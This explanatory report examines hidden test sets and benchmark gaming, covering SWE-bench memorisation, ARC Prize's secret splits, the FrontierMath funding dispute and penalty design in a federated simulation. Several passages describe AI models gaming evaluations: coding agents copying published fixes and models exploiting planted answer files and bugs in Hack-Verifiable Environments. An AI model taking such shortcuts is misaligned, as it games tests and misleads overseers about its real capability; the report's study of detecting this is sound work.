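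The good result for leading models may not hold on other benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some tasks in this popular coding benchmark, including parts of the original programmers' fixes. The evaluator doesn't show a model the tests while it works, but the tasks come from open-source projects whose fixes have been public for years. OpenAI also found that models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to solve it. Without a matched set of new tasks, though, nobody can tell how many points this added to their scores.

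### Public and private code

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-Bench Pro*, a replacement with three sets of tasks. In each task, an agent must fix a fault or add a feature in an existing program.

| Set | Tasks | Source | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Tasks and scores |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Neither |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 start-ups' private code | Scores only |

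Scale Labs' results page for its *SWE-Bench Pro* benchmark reports that Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the commercial ones, while GPT-5 solved 23.1% and 14.9%. If the tasks were independent, GPT-5's drop of 8.2 percentage points would be about three standard errors, but Claude's drop of 4.9 points would be less than two and could be due to chance. Tasks from the same project tend to be similar, so the true uncertainty is larger.

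Even a clear drop wouldn't establish overfitting. Start-ups' code may be harder to work with than well-known open-source projects, and Scale Labs itself describes the private set as harder. The held-out set would make a better comparison, since Deng and colleagues designed it to mirror the public one, but Scale Labs doesn't plan to put those scores on its public leaderboards. (The held-out projects are also open source, so a model may have trained on their code even though the choice of tasks is secret.)

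More recent models show the same pattern. Morph's *SWE-Bench Pro*, a software vendor's summary of the private leaderboard as of September 2026, lists Muse Spark 1.1 at 51.5%, ten points below its public score. GPT-5.4 scored 43.4%, a drop of 15.7 points. Comparing the drops removes the effect of any extra difficulty in the private tasks that affects both models equally. But with only 276 private tasks, the 5.7-point difference between the drops could easily be chance.

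Morph also lists GPT-5 at 41.8% on the public set and 14.9% on the private set, which looks like a drop of 27 points instead of eight. The 41.8% probably comes from a later run in which the agent could take up to 250 turns instead of 50. Two scores are comparable only if the agent had the same tools and limits for both.

### When the hidden tests are wrong

A hidden test can also fail a correct program. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. An automatic review confirmed problems in 200 of the 731 tasks, and software engineers found problems in 249. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that called for one space when its test required two. Other tests passed incomplete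 work.

OpenAI sells some of the models that this benchmark ranks, but an outside audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, also found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable as written. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark on July 8, 2026, less than five months after making it, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

Besides adding noise, badly written hidden tests can reward memorisation, which they were supposed to expose. A model that has memorised the original fix will know about the unexplained second space, while one that follows the instructions will fail. The best public score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could have passed them through luck, memory or lax tests, and we can't tell which from the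 score alone.

### Three levels of secrecy

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on puzzles they haven't seen before, divides its tasks by who can see them. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) gives the current sizes as 1,000 public training tasks and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each:

- The public set is open to everyone, and developers can score themselves on it.
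- The semi-private set goes to companies' servers when ARC Prize tests their models. The companies have to agree not to keep the data, but some of it could still leak.
- The private set is for a competition in which programs run without internet access. Only a few trusted people can see it.

ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small games without instructions, has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones.

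ARC Prize accepts an outside team's score only if its public and semi-private results are close enough. The largest gap allowed is 10 points for the first version of the test, 3 for the second and 15 for the third. Three points is very strict for sets of 120 tasks. If the tasks were random draws and a solver's true accuracy was 75% on both sets, the standard error of the difference would be 5.6 points, and the solver would exceed the limit more than half the time without any gaming. Matching the sets by difficulty, as ARC Prize does, makes agreement more likely.

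A small gap between public and hidden scores can also have innocent causes. The system in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) scored 76.1% on the public set and 72.9% on the semi-private one. Land notes that the official run lacked some tools and coincided with failures at the model provider.

ARC Prize also watches for a gap that narrows over time, since this could mean the semi-private tasks have leaked. A leak raises the semi-private score, so a model that has seen both sets may have no gap. But even without a leak, the gap has to narrow as models approach 100% on both sets.

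A private test set can fail even if its puzzles never leak. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a company can have a model generate huge numbers of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on them. If the private puzzles are much like the public ones, the model will do well on both without becoming better at unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize suspects that this happened with the first two versions of the benchmark, perhaps unintentionally. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning although nobody had told it the code.

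ARC Prize therefore made the private games in the third version a different kind from the public ones. This makes narrow training less useful, but it also makes the gap between public and private scores harder to interpret. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while ARC Prize calls them harder than the semi-private games in its current policy. An outsider can't be sure whether a model that wasn't trained narrowly on the public games should score higher on those or on the hidden ones. GSM1k's questions match the public ones, so a drop in score is easy to interpret, but the test can't reveal a model that has learned only that type of question.

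### What a hidden split can reveal

| Type of gaming | Does a hidden split reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Memorising the visible items | Yes, if the hidden items are new and equally hard |
| Special-casing the visible tests | Usually, if there are enough hidden tests |
| Training narrowly on one type of task | Only if the hidden set includes other types |
| Learning the hidden items from a leak | No, because the hidden score rises too |
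| Getting correct answers by a forbidden route | No, because the answers are correct |
| Neglecting tasks that neither set covers | No |

In an extreme example of the first type, ARC Prize published a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human players' moves, which would be useless on a new game. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports almost perfect scores on the same 25 games using much more general methods, but treats the scores only as evidence about those games.

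The forbidden routes are a particular problem for coding agents because they can search files and sometimes the internet. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes agents that find the original fix for a bug online instead of working it out. The fix is correct, so it passes any reasonable hidden test. But the score is weak evidence that the agent can repair a bug nobody has fixed before.

Evaluators can detect some of these shortcuts by planting them. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), Roth, Samanta and colleagues hid answer files, exploitable bugs and opponents' instructions in 21 text games and automatically recorded whenever a model used one. Twelve models used them in 17% of runs on average. The rate tended to rise as games got harder, and forbidding hacks reduced it but didn't eliminate it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the method to 89 real coding tasks.

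Planted shortcuts reveal only the kinds of cheating that the evaluator thought of, and results for one kind don't carry over well to another. GPT-5.4, for example, never opened a hidden answer file but exploited a planted bug in 28% of runs. Planting shortcuts also doesn't measure welfare, so it works best alongside hidden tests.

Tasks outside both sets are harder to deal with. Truong and colleagues propose hiding which tasks might come up, which can discourage narrow training but can't measure performance on a task the evaluator never tests. The weakness in Claude's C Compiler was found only because someone thought to include invalid programs in the held-out tests.

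## Acting on a hidden score: penalties, disclosure and custody

To deter gaming, a server has to attach consequences to the hidden score, for example by making it part of the reward or fining clients. Kim and colleagues tried both in their stylised simulation, and neither recovered much of the lost welfare.

### The simulated federation

In the simulation, 30% of the clients game the public metric by favouring the data that count most in it. Each client, honest or gaming, has its own threshold and joins the next round only if it expects to gain more than that. The gain depends partly on how many others join, because a model with few contributors is worth less to everyone.

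In the simulation, welfare fell from 0.952 to 0.325 when 30% of the clients gamed the metric. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, the same share reduced tail accuracy by only 4%, so the simulation is a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size.

### Giving the hidden score more weight

Kim and colleagues built the rewarded metric from a public part and a private part:

M = ρ_pub × M_pub + (1 − ρ_pub) × M_priv.

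The public weight, ρ_pub, is the share of the metric that comes from public tests. The researchers lowered it from 1.0 to 0.2 and did not change the reward and penalty rules. The table's last column, which is not in their paper, shows the gap divided by the public weight.

| Public weight | Welfare (W) | Participation | PoG | Gap (M − W) | Gap ÷ public weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.341 | 0.673 | 0.642 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
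| 0.8 | 0.331 | 0.652 | 0.652 | 0.045 | 0.056 |
| 0.6 | 0.325 | 0.638 | 0.658 | 0.033 | 0.055 |
| 0.4 | 0.317 | 0.621 | 0.667 | 0.021 | 0.053 |
| 0.2 | 0.309 | 0.603 | 0.675 | 0.011 | 0.055 |

Welfare and participation both fell and the Price of Gaming rose, but an operator who watched only the gap would think the problem had almost disappeared.

The gap narrowed mostly because of arithmetic. If the private part tracks welfare, M_priv equals W, and the formula gives

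M − W = ρ_pub × (M_pub − W).

The last column therefore shows the gap for the public part alone, which stayed near 0.055 throughout. If it had stayed at exactly 0.058, lowering the public weight to 0.2 would still have reduced the overall gap to 0.012. With a public weight of zero, the overall gap would be zero whatever the clients did, because the server would be comparing welfare with itself.

An operator should therefore compare the hidden score with the public score itself, not with a blend of the two. In the three-hospital example, when the large hospital gamed the metric, the public score was 0.942 and the hidden melanoma score was 0.60, a gap of 0.342. A blend with a public weight of 0.2 would be 0.668, only 0.068 above the hidden score.

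The blend can still be a good basis for payment, as long as the server monitors the two scores separately. With that weight, leaving out the melanomas would lower the large hospital's rewarded score from 0.819 to 0.668, although it would raise the public score by 0.047. Gaming would no longer raise the hospital's rewarded score once the public weight fell below about 81%.

### Why welfare fell

Welfare per participating client was 0.507 at a public weight of 1.0 and 0.512 at 0.2, so nearly all the welfare loss came from clients leaving. Rewards in the simulation rise with M. Giving the private part more weight removed some of the inflation from M, which reduced the rewards for both honest and gaming clients. A server might avoid this by raising the reward for a given M at the same time, but Kim and colleagues kept the reward formula fixed.

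The steady ratio also suggests that the gaming clients kept gaming as before. As in the Fashion-MNIST experiment, Kim and colleagues fixed which clients were gaming, so the results are little evidence of whether a real hospital would restore its melanoma cases once the hidden score counted.

### What the proof about private tests assumes

Kim and colleagues also have a mathematical argument for private tests. They measure how easily clients can game a metric with a manipulability index, which is the largest value of

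[ΔM]₊ / ([ΔW]₊ + ε)

over every client and every change of behaviour considered feasible. The plus sign means that a negative change counts as zero, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The index is high when a client can raise the metric a lot while improving welfare little or not at all.

Under their Proposition 6.4, if two policies differ only in the public weight, the one with the lower weight never has the higher index. This assumes that rewards rise with M and depend on no other score, and that clients can change the private score only by changing welfare. Suppose a trick raises the public score by 0.05 without changing welfare. It raises M by 0.05 if the public weight is 1.0, but by only 0.01 if the weight is 0.2. With ε at 0.001, lowering the weight from 1.0 to 0.2 reduces the index from 50 to 10.

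The published proof covers only changes that don't affect welfare, and the result can fail for changes that do. If a client improves the private score and welfare by 0.05 each without affecting the public score, its index rises from zero when the metric is wholly public to about 0.8 when the public weight is 0.2, even though the change is useful. This rarely matters, because any available trick has a far higher index and so determines the maximum.

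The assumption about the private score matters much more. Suppose the hospitals obtained the hidden melanomas and memorised them, raising the private score from 0.80 to 0.95 without benefiting patients. This would not change M if the metric were wholly public, but it would raise M by 0.12 if the public weight were 0.2. Shifting weight to a hidden test therefore also increases the incentive to steal it.

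### The smallest penalty that deters gaming

A server can also leave the metric alone and fine clients. Kim and colleagues write a client's payoff as

U = V − αD,

where V is what it earns before penalties, α is the size of the penalty, and D is its exposure, meaning how often it can expect the server to detect a violation. Honest clients have some exposure too, because tests and audits make mistakes. Gaming stops paying when

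α ≥ (V_gaming − V_honest) / (D_gaming − D_honest).

In an invented example, a hospital earns an extra €3,000 a round by leaving out its melanomas. The table compares two tests. The last row covers the case in which nine of 30 hospitals are gaming the metric.

| | Stronger test | Weaker test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of flagging a gaming hospital | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of flagging an honest hospital | 10% | 10% |
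| Smallest penalty that deters | €7,500 | €30,000 |
| Average cost to an honest hospital per round | €750 | €3,000 |
| Share of flagged hospitals that are honest | 32% | 54% |

With the stronger test, the difference in exposure is 0.4, so the penalty has to be 3/0.4, or 7.5. With the weaker test, the difference is 0.1, so the penalty has to be four times as large. At that larger penalty, honest hospitals lose as much to mistaken fines as a gaming hospital gains by gaming, and some would probably leave. If the test flagged both kinds of hospital equally often, no penalty would deter gaming.

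A hidden tail score by itself is a weak test of any one client, because it measures the shared model. By the earlier estimate, each gaming client in the Fashion-MNIST experiment lowered tail accuracy by only about 0.4 points. Suppose the server fines all 30 clients whenever the score falls below some threshold, and the score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.75 points. One client's decision to game then raises the chance of a fine by at most 21 percentage points, so the fine would have to exceed €14,000 to outweigh a gain of €3,000. With the threshold set where it deters gaming most, clients would pay that fine in about 40% of rounds even if nobody gamed.

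The hidden score is therefore more useful for deciding when to audit. The server can then base fines on what the audit finds about a particular client.

### Stronger penalties in the simulation

Kim and colleagues also varied the penalty in their simulation. The last column of the table, which is not in their paper, shows welfare divided by participation.

| Penalty strength | PoG | Welfare | Participation | Welfare ÷ participation |
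|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.668 | 0.316 | 0.637 | 0.496 |
| 0.5 | 0.665 | 0.319 | 0.636 | 0.502 |
| 0.7 | 0.658 | 0.325 | 0.638 | 0.509 |
| 1.0 | 0.651 | 0.332 | 0.636 | 0.522 |
| 1.5 | 0.643 | 0.340 | 0.632 | 0.538 |

Making the penalty five times as strong raised welfare by 0.024, about 4% of the welfare lost to gaming. Participation barely changed, and welfare per participating client rose from 0.496 to 0.538. Penalties thus had an effect that changing the public weight did not, although it is unclear from the averages whether gaming clients gamed less or took part less often.

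Kim and colleagues interpret these results as showing a range of penalties that reduce gaming without driving clients away. The simulation does have such a range, but the benefit is small. Gaming still reduced welfare by 64% at the strongest penalty, so the results don't show how large a penalty would have to be to stop it.

### Penalties and useful cooperation

Penalties can also discourage useful cooperation. Two hospitals that pool their melanoma data may train better models, but their updates may become so similar that the server flags them as possible collusion. Kim and colleagues define a second threshold, the penalty above which all such cooperation stops. They state that the smallest penalty that deters gaming is never above this threshold, which would leave room for a penalty that stops gaming without ending cooperation.

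The proof doesn't establish this, because its crucial step allows the range of suitable penalties to be empty, in which case the two thresholds can come in the opposite order. A second version in the appendix also requires that the server not penalise cooperation more heavily than gaming, but that isn't enough either.

For example, suppose pooling earns each of the two hospitals €1,000 a round and raises their chance of a fine by 20 percentage points. They will stop pooling if the penalty exceeds €5,000. With the stronger test in the earlier example, gaming stops only at €7,500. No single penalty can therefore stop gaming without also stopping pooling, even though pooling attracts half as much suspicion as gaming.

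A better test would solve the problem. If gaming raised the chance of a fine by 80 percentage points, a penalty of €3,750 would deter it, and any penalty between that and €5,000 would still leave the pooling worthwhile. The server could also let hospitals register joint work in advance so that it doesn't wrongly flag their similar updates as collusion.

### When clients leave because others have left

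The damage from a harsh penalty can spread beyond the penalized clients. If ten clients leave and the poorer model leads five more to leave in the next round, and each later wave is also half the size of the last, about 20 clients leave in total. If the first ten departures instead lead to 12 more and the waves keep growing, participation may collapse.

Kim and colleagues prove that participation always settles at a single level if a change in one round causes a smaller change in the next, however many clients take part. They recommend that the server monitor for falling and unstable participation, together with clusters of related incidents, and switch automatically to a safer policy, such as stricter audits or publishing less about the metric. But participation fell in their simulation when public tests counted for less, so an operator should try such a policy on a small scale before relying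 on it in an emergency.

### What to tell participants

Fines can deter clients only if the clients know about them, but detailed feedback can help them game the test. Kim and colleagues recommend restricting access to the exact contents of the test, the signals that trigger an audit and the thresholds for detection. The server can still publish what counts as a violation. For example, a hospital can know that it must not leave out melanomas it holds without knowing which pattern of scores would trigger an audit.

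Honest hospitals also need to know how well the model is doing, and every form of limited feedback has a cost for them:

- **Coarse scores** can conceal the harm. If the server in the Fashion-MNIST experiment had published tail accuracy in five-point bands, 0.898 and 0.862 would both have fallen between 0.85 and 0.90, and clients would have seen no change. Two-point bands would have revealed the fall.
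- **Delayed scores** let mistakes continue. A hospital whose software accidentally drops rare cases might not find out for ten rounds.
- **Group scores**, such as accuracy on melanomas in patients with dark skin, tell hospitals which cases to look for without revealing how any one of them did. But if only one hospital treats many such patients, the others will know whose result it is.

The server should check every round and delay only its reports. If it checks only every tenth round, a gaming hospital can earn €30,000 between checks. With a difference in exposure of 0.4 per check, the penalty needed to deter gaming would rise from €7,500 to €75,000.

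### Appeals

Even with the stronger test in the example, about a third of the flagged hospitals are honest, so a client needs some way to challenge a penalty based on a score it can't inspect. Kim and colleagues recommend an appeal and a chance to correct the problem, but they don't describe a procedure.

A reviewer who works for neither side could examine the hidden images and the hospital's records. The reviewer could ask another doctor to relabel the doubtful images, and could then recalculate the score and check whether the hospital had melanomas that it didn't use. The hospital wouldn't need to see the hidden images, but if the reviewer did show it some, the server should remove those from the test.

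The server should wait until an appeal is decided before collecting the fine, and it should publish how many appeals succeed. If the test is known to make many mistakes but reviewers almost never side with a hospital, clients will have good reason to distrust the process.

### The dispute over FrontierMath

Participants also need to trust whoever holds the test. An evaluator can easily lose that trust, as a dispute over FrontierMath showed in January 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI had announced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, two months earlier. It kept almost all the problems secret, and many people assumed that no AI company could see them.

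On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved about 25% of the FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support for the benchmark at about the same time. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, then complained that many contributors had not known about the funding. They had signed confidentiality agreements and followed strict rules to keep their problems from leaking. According to The Decoder, more than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems.

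Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's model, but it couldn't show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. It had also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement.

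Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied to the LessWrong post, saying the organisation had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for openness. Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Critics answered that a company could benefit without training on the problems, by testing many experimental models on them and keeping whatever changes raised the score. This would make the hidden test a private validation set for one competitor. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help, since nobody outside could check whether OpenAI had kept it.

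Besiroglu also pointed to the set of problems whose solutions OpenAI didn't have, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said the organisation was still developing it. OpenAI's result for o3 therefore had no independent check at the time. Montti, in Search Engine Journal, quotes Glazer as saying that Epoch AI would choose these problems at random from a larger batch, which would make scores on the two sets comparable.

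### Did OpenAI's access help its models?

Later results allow a rough check. FrontierMath's first three tiers run from undergraduate problems to ones for advanced graduate students, and the fourth is research-level mathematics. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro did on problems whose solutions the company had and on those whose solutions it didn't have:

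| | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch AI held them back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. The ten-point difference in the first row has a standard error of about 7.5 points, and the difference in the second row is the opposite of what an unfair advantage would produce. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, also showed no sign of an advantage. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved were among the 20 held back, while chance alone would give three or four.

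These results make a very large advantage unlikely, but they can't rule out a modest one. With 53 problems held back, only an advantage of about 21 points or more would have at least an 80% chance of being detected. As with GSM1k, the comparison would also miss training aimed narrowly at this type of problem.

### Errors that secrecy helped to preserve

The answers themselves turned out to be a more damaging problem. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a full audit, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported errors in 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

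The errors had lasted about a year and a half. Secrecy probably made them harder to find, since few people outside Epoch AI and OpenAI could check the solutions. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model's score rose after the corrections, while the ranking stayed much the same. The errors would therefore have mattered little to an evaluator that used the old scores only to compare models, but an evaluator that fined companies for scoring below a fixed threshold would have fined some of them because of errors in its own test.

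OpenAI's access evidently didn't guarantee it the lead. On the corrected test, Claude Fable 5 from its competitor Anthropic took first place, with 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on the fourth.

Epoch AI has since changed how it builds and pays for some of its tests. It promised to tell contributors about funding and access before they take part, and *Our funding* now lists its grants and their amounts. The foundation Schmidt Sciences paid for the benchmark in *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, which contains problems that nobody had solved. Epoch AI sells access to the programs that check solutions, but has committed to offering it to everyone on the same terms. It publishes solved problems and removes them from the test.

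Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes a further set of 68 open problems, released in September 2026 and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The computer checks each proof directly, so there is no secret answer key that could be stolen or contain errors. This approach works only if a computer can verify that an answer is correct. A server can't check a melanoma diagnosis, for example, without a record of what the patient had.

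### Evaluators that also sell training data

An evaluator can favour a participant even if it never shows anyone the test. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) raises this concern about companies that rank AI models on private tests and also sell training data to the models' developers. Such a company might design tests that favour its clients. Scale AI, for example, ranked models from OpenAI and Cohere while listing both companies as customers. Bansal and Maini saw no such effect in Scale AI's rankings at the time, and they don't report that it has happened elsewhere.

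Bias could also arise unintentionally if the same people write a model's training data and later judge its answers. Bansal and Maini simulated this with two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in place of two companies' staff. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a copy of a smaller model on each set. Both judges then compared the two copies' answers to 805 new questions.

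GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, but Claude did so only 39.1% of the time. On the rating scale that chatbot leaderboards use, that copy was seven points ahead according to GPT-4o and 81 behind according to Claude. Neither copy had seen the test questions, so keeping the questions secret would not have prevented the disagreement.

Bansal and Maini calculate a separate bias for each judge, 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude. But both figures come from the same difference of 93 votes, and the experiment had no neutral judge, so the bias could come entirely from one judge or partly from each. Human experts may also behave differently from language models.

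They recommend that evaluators disclose their financial ties and that different organisations handle training and evaluation. A federation lacks this separation if doctors at a client hospital label the hidden images. The shared model will have learned how that hospital's doctors label doubtful cases, so its score will be too high. Doctors from outside the federation would be a safer choice.

### Third-party custody

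The simplest arrangement is to give the test to an organisation with no stake in the result. Epoch AI was separate from the companies it tested, so the FrontierMath dispute shows that the contract matters as much as independence. The contract should state who owns the examples, who can see them and who pays. It should forbid participants to use the examples for training or internal testing, and allow the custodian to disclose these terms from the start.

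Custody can also be divided. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* mentions 16 runs of an OpenAI agent, which OpenAI conducted and Epoch AI graded. This arrangement keeps the solutions from the company if it doesn't already have them, but the company still sees the problems and controls how its model runs. In a federation, the server can send the shared model to a custodian, which runs the whole test and returns only the scores. The hospitals could all pay the custodian a fixed fee, so that none could threaten to withdraw funding after a bad result.

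### Published hashes

A dishonest custodian could still replace inconvenient test images after seeing the scores. An honest custodian can prove it hasn't done this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the test, a short code calculated from the files, before the first round. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the images from it. When the custodian releases the test, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the images and labels are the original ones.

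The custodian should add a long random string to each file before hashing it. Otherwise a hospital that suspected one of its images was in the test could hash its copy with each possible label and look for a match. If each image had its own hash, a reviewer could check a disputed image during an appeal without opening the rest of the test.

A hash can't show that the labels are right or that nobody has leaked the images. Publishing a hash of FrontierMath would not have revealed OpenAI's access, and it would have certified the benchmark's wrong answers along with the correct ones.

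### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed part of their memory and sign a statement identifying the program. A company could supply its encrypted model and an evaluator its encrypted questions, and the processor would release only the total score. The company wouldn't have to reveal its model, and the evaluator wouldn't have to send its questions to the company's servers. Everyone would still have to trust the processor's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to extract secrets from several such processors. The evaluator would still have to limit how many scores it released.

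A federation could use the same technology on the clients' side. A hospital could train in the sealed memory and prove that the program used every image the hospital supplied. But the hospital could remove its melanoma images before supplying the rest, so an auditor would still have to compare the training data with the hospital's medical records.

### Release after retirement

Publishing a retired test can also help correct past decisions. If the labels turn out to be wrong, the server can identify and refund unjustified penalties, provided it has kept the model's answer to every image in every round.

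Publication comes too late for a client that has already left because of an unfair fine, so it can't replace appeals. If patients haven't agreed to have their photographs published, the custodian could give the retired images to an independent auditor and publish only the auditor's corrections and the revised scores.
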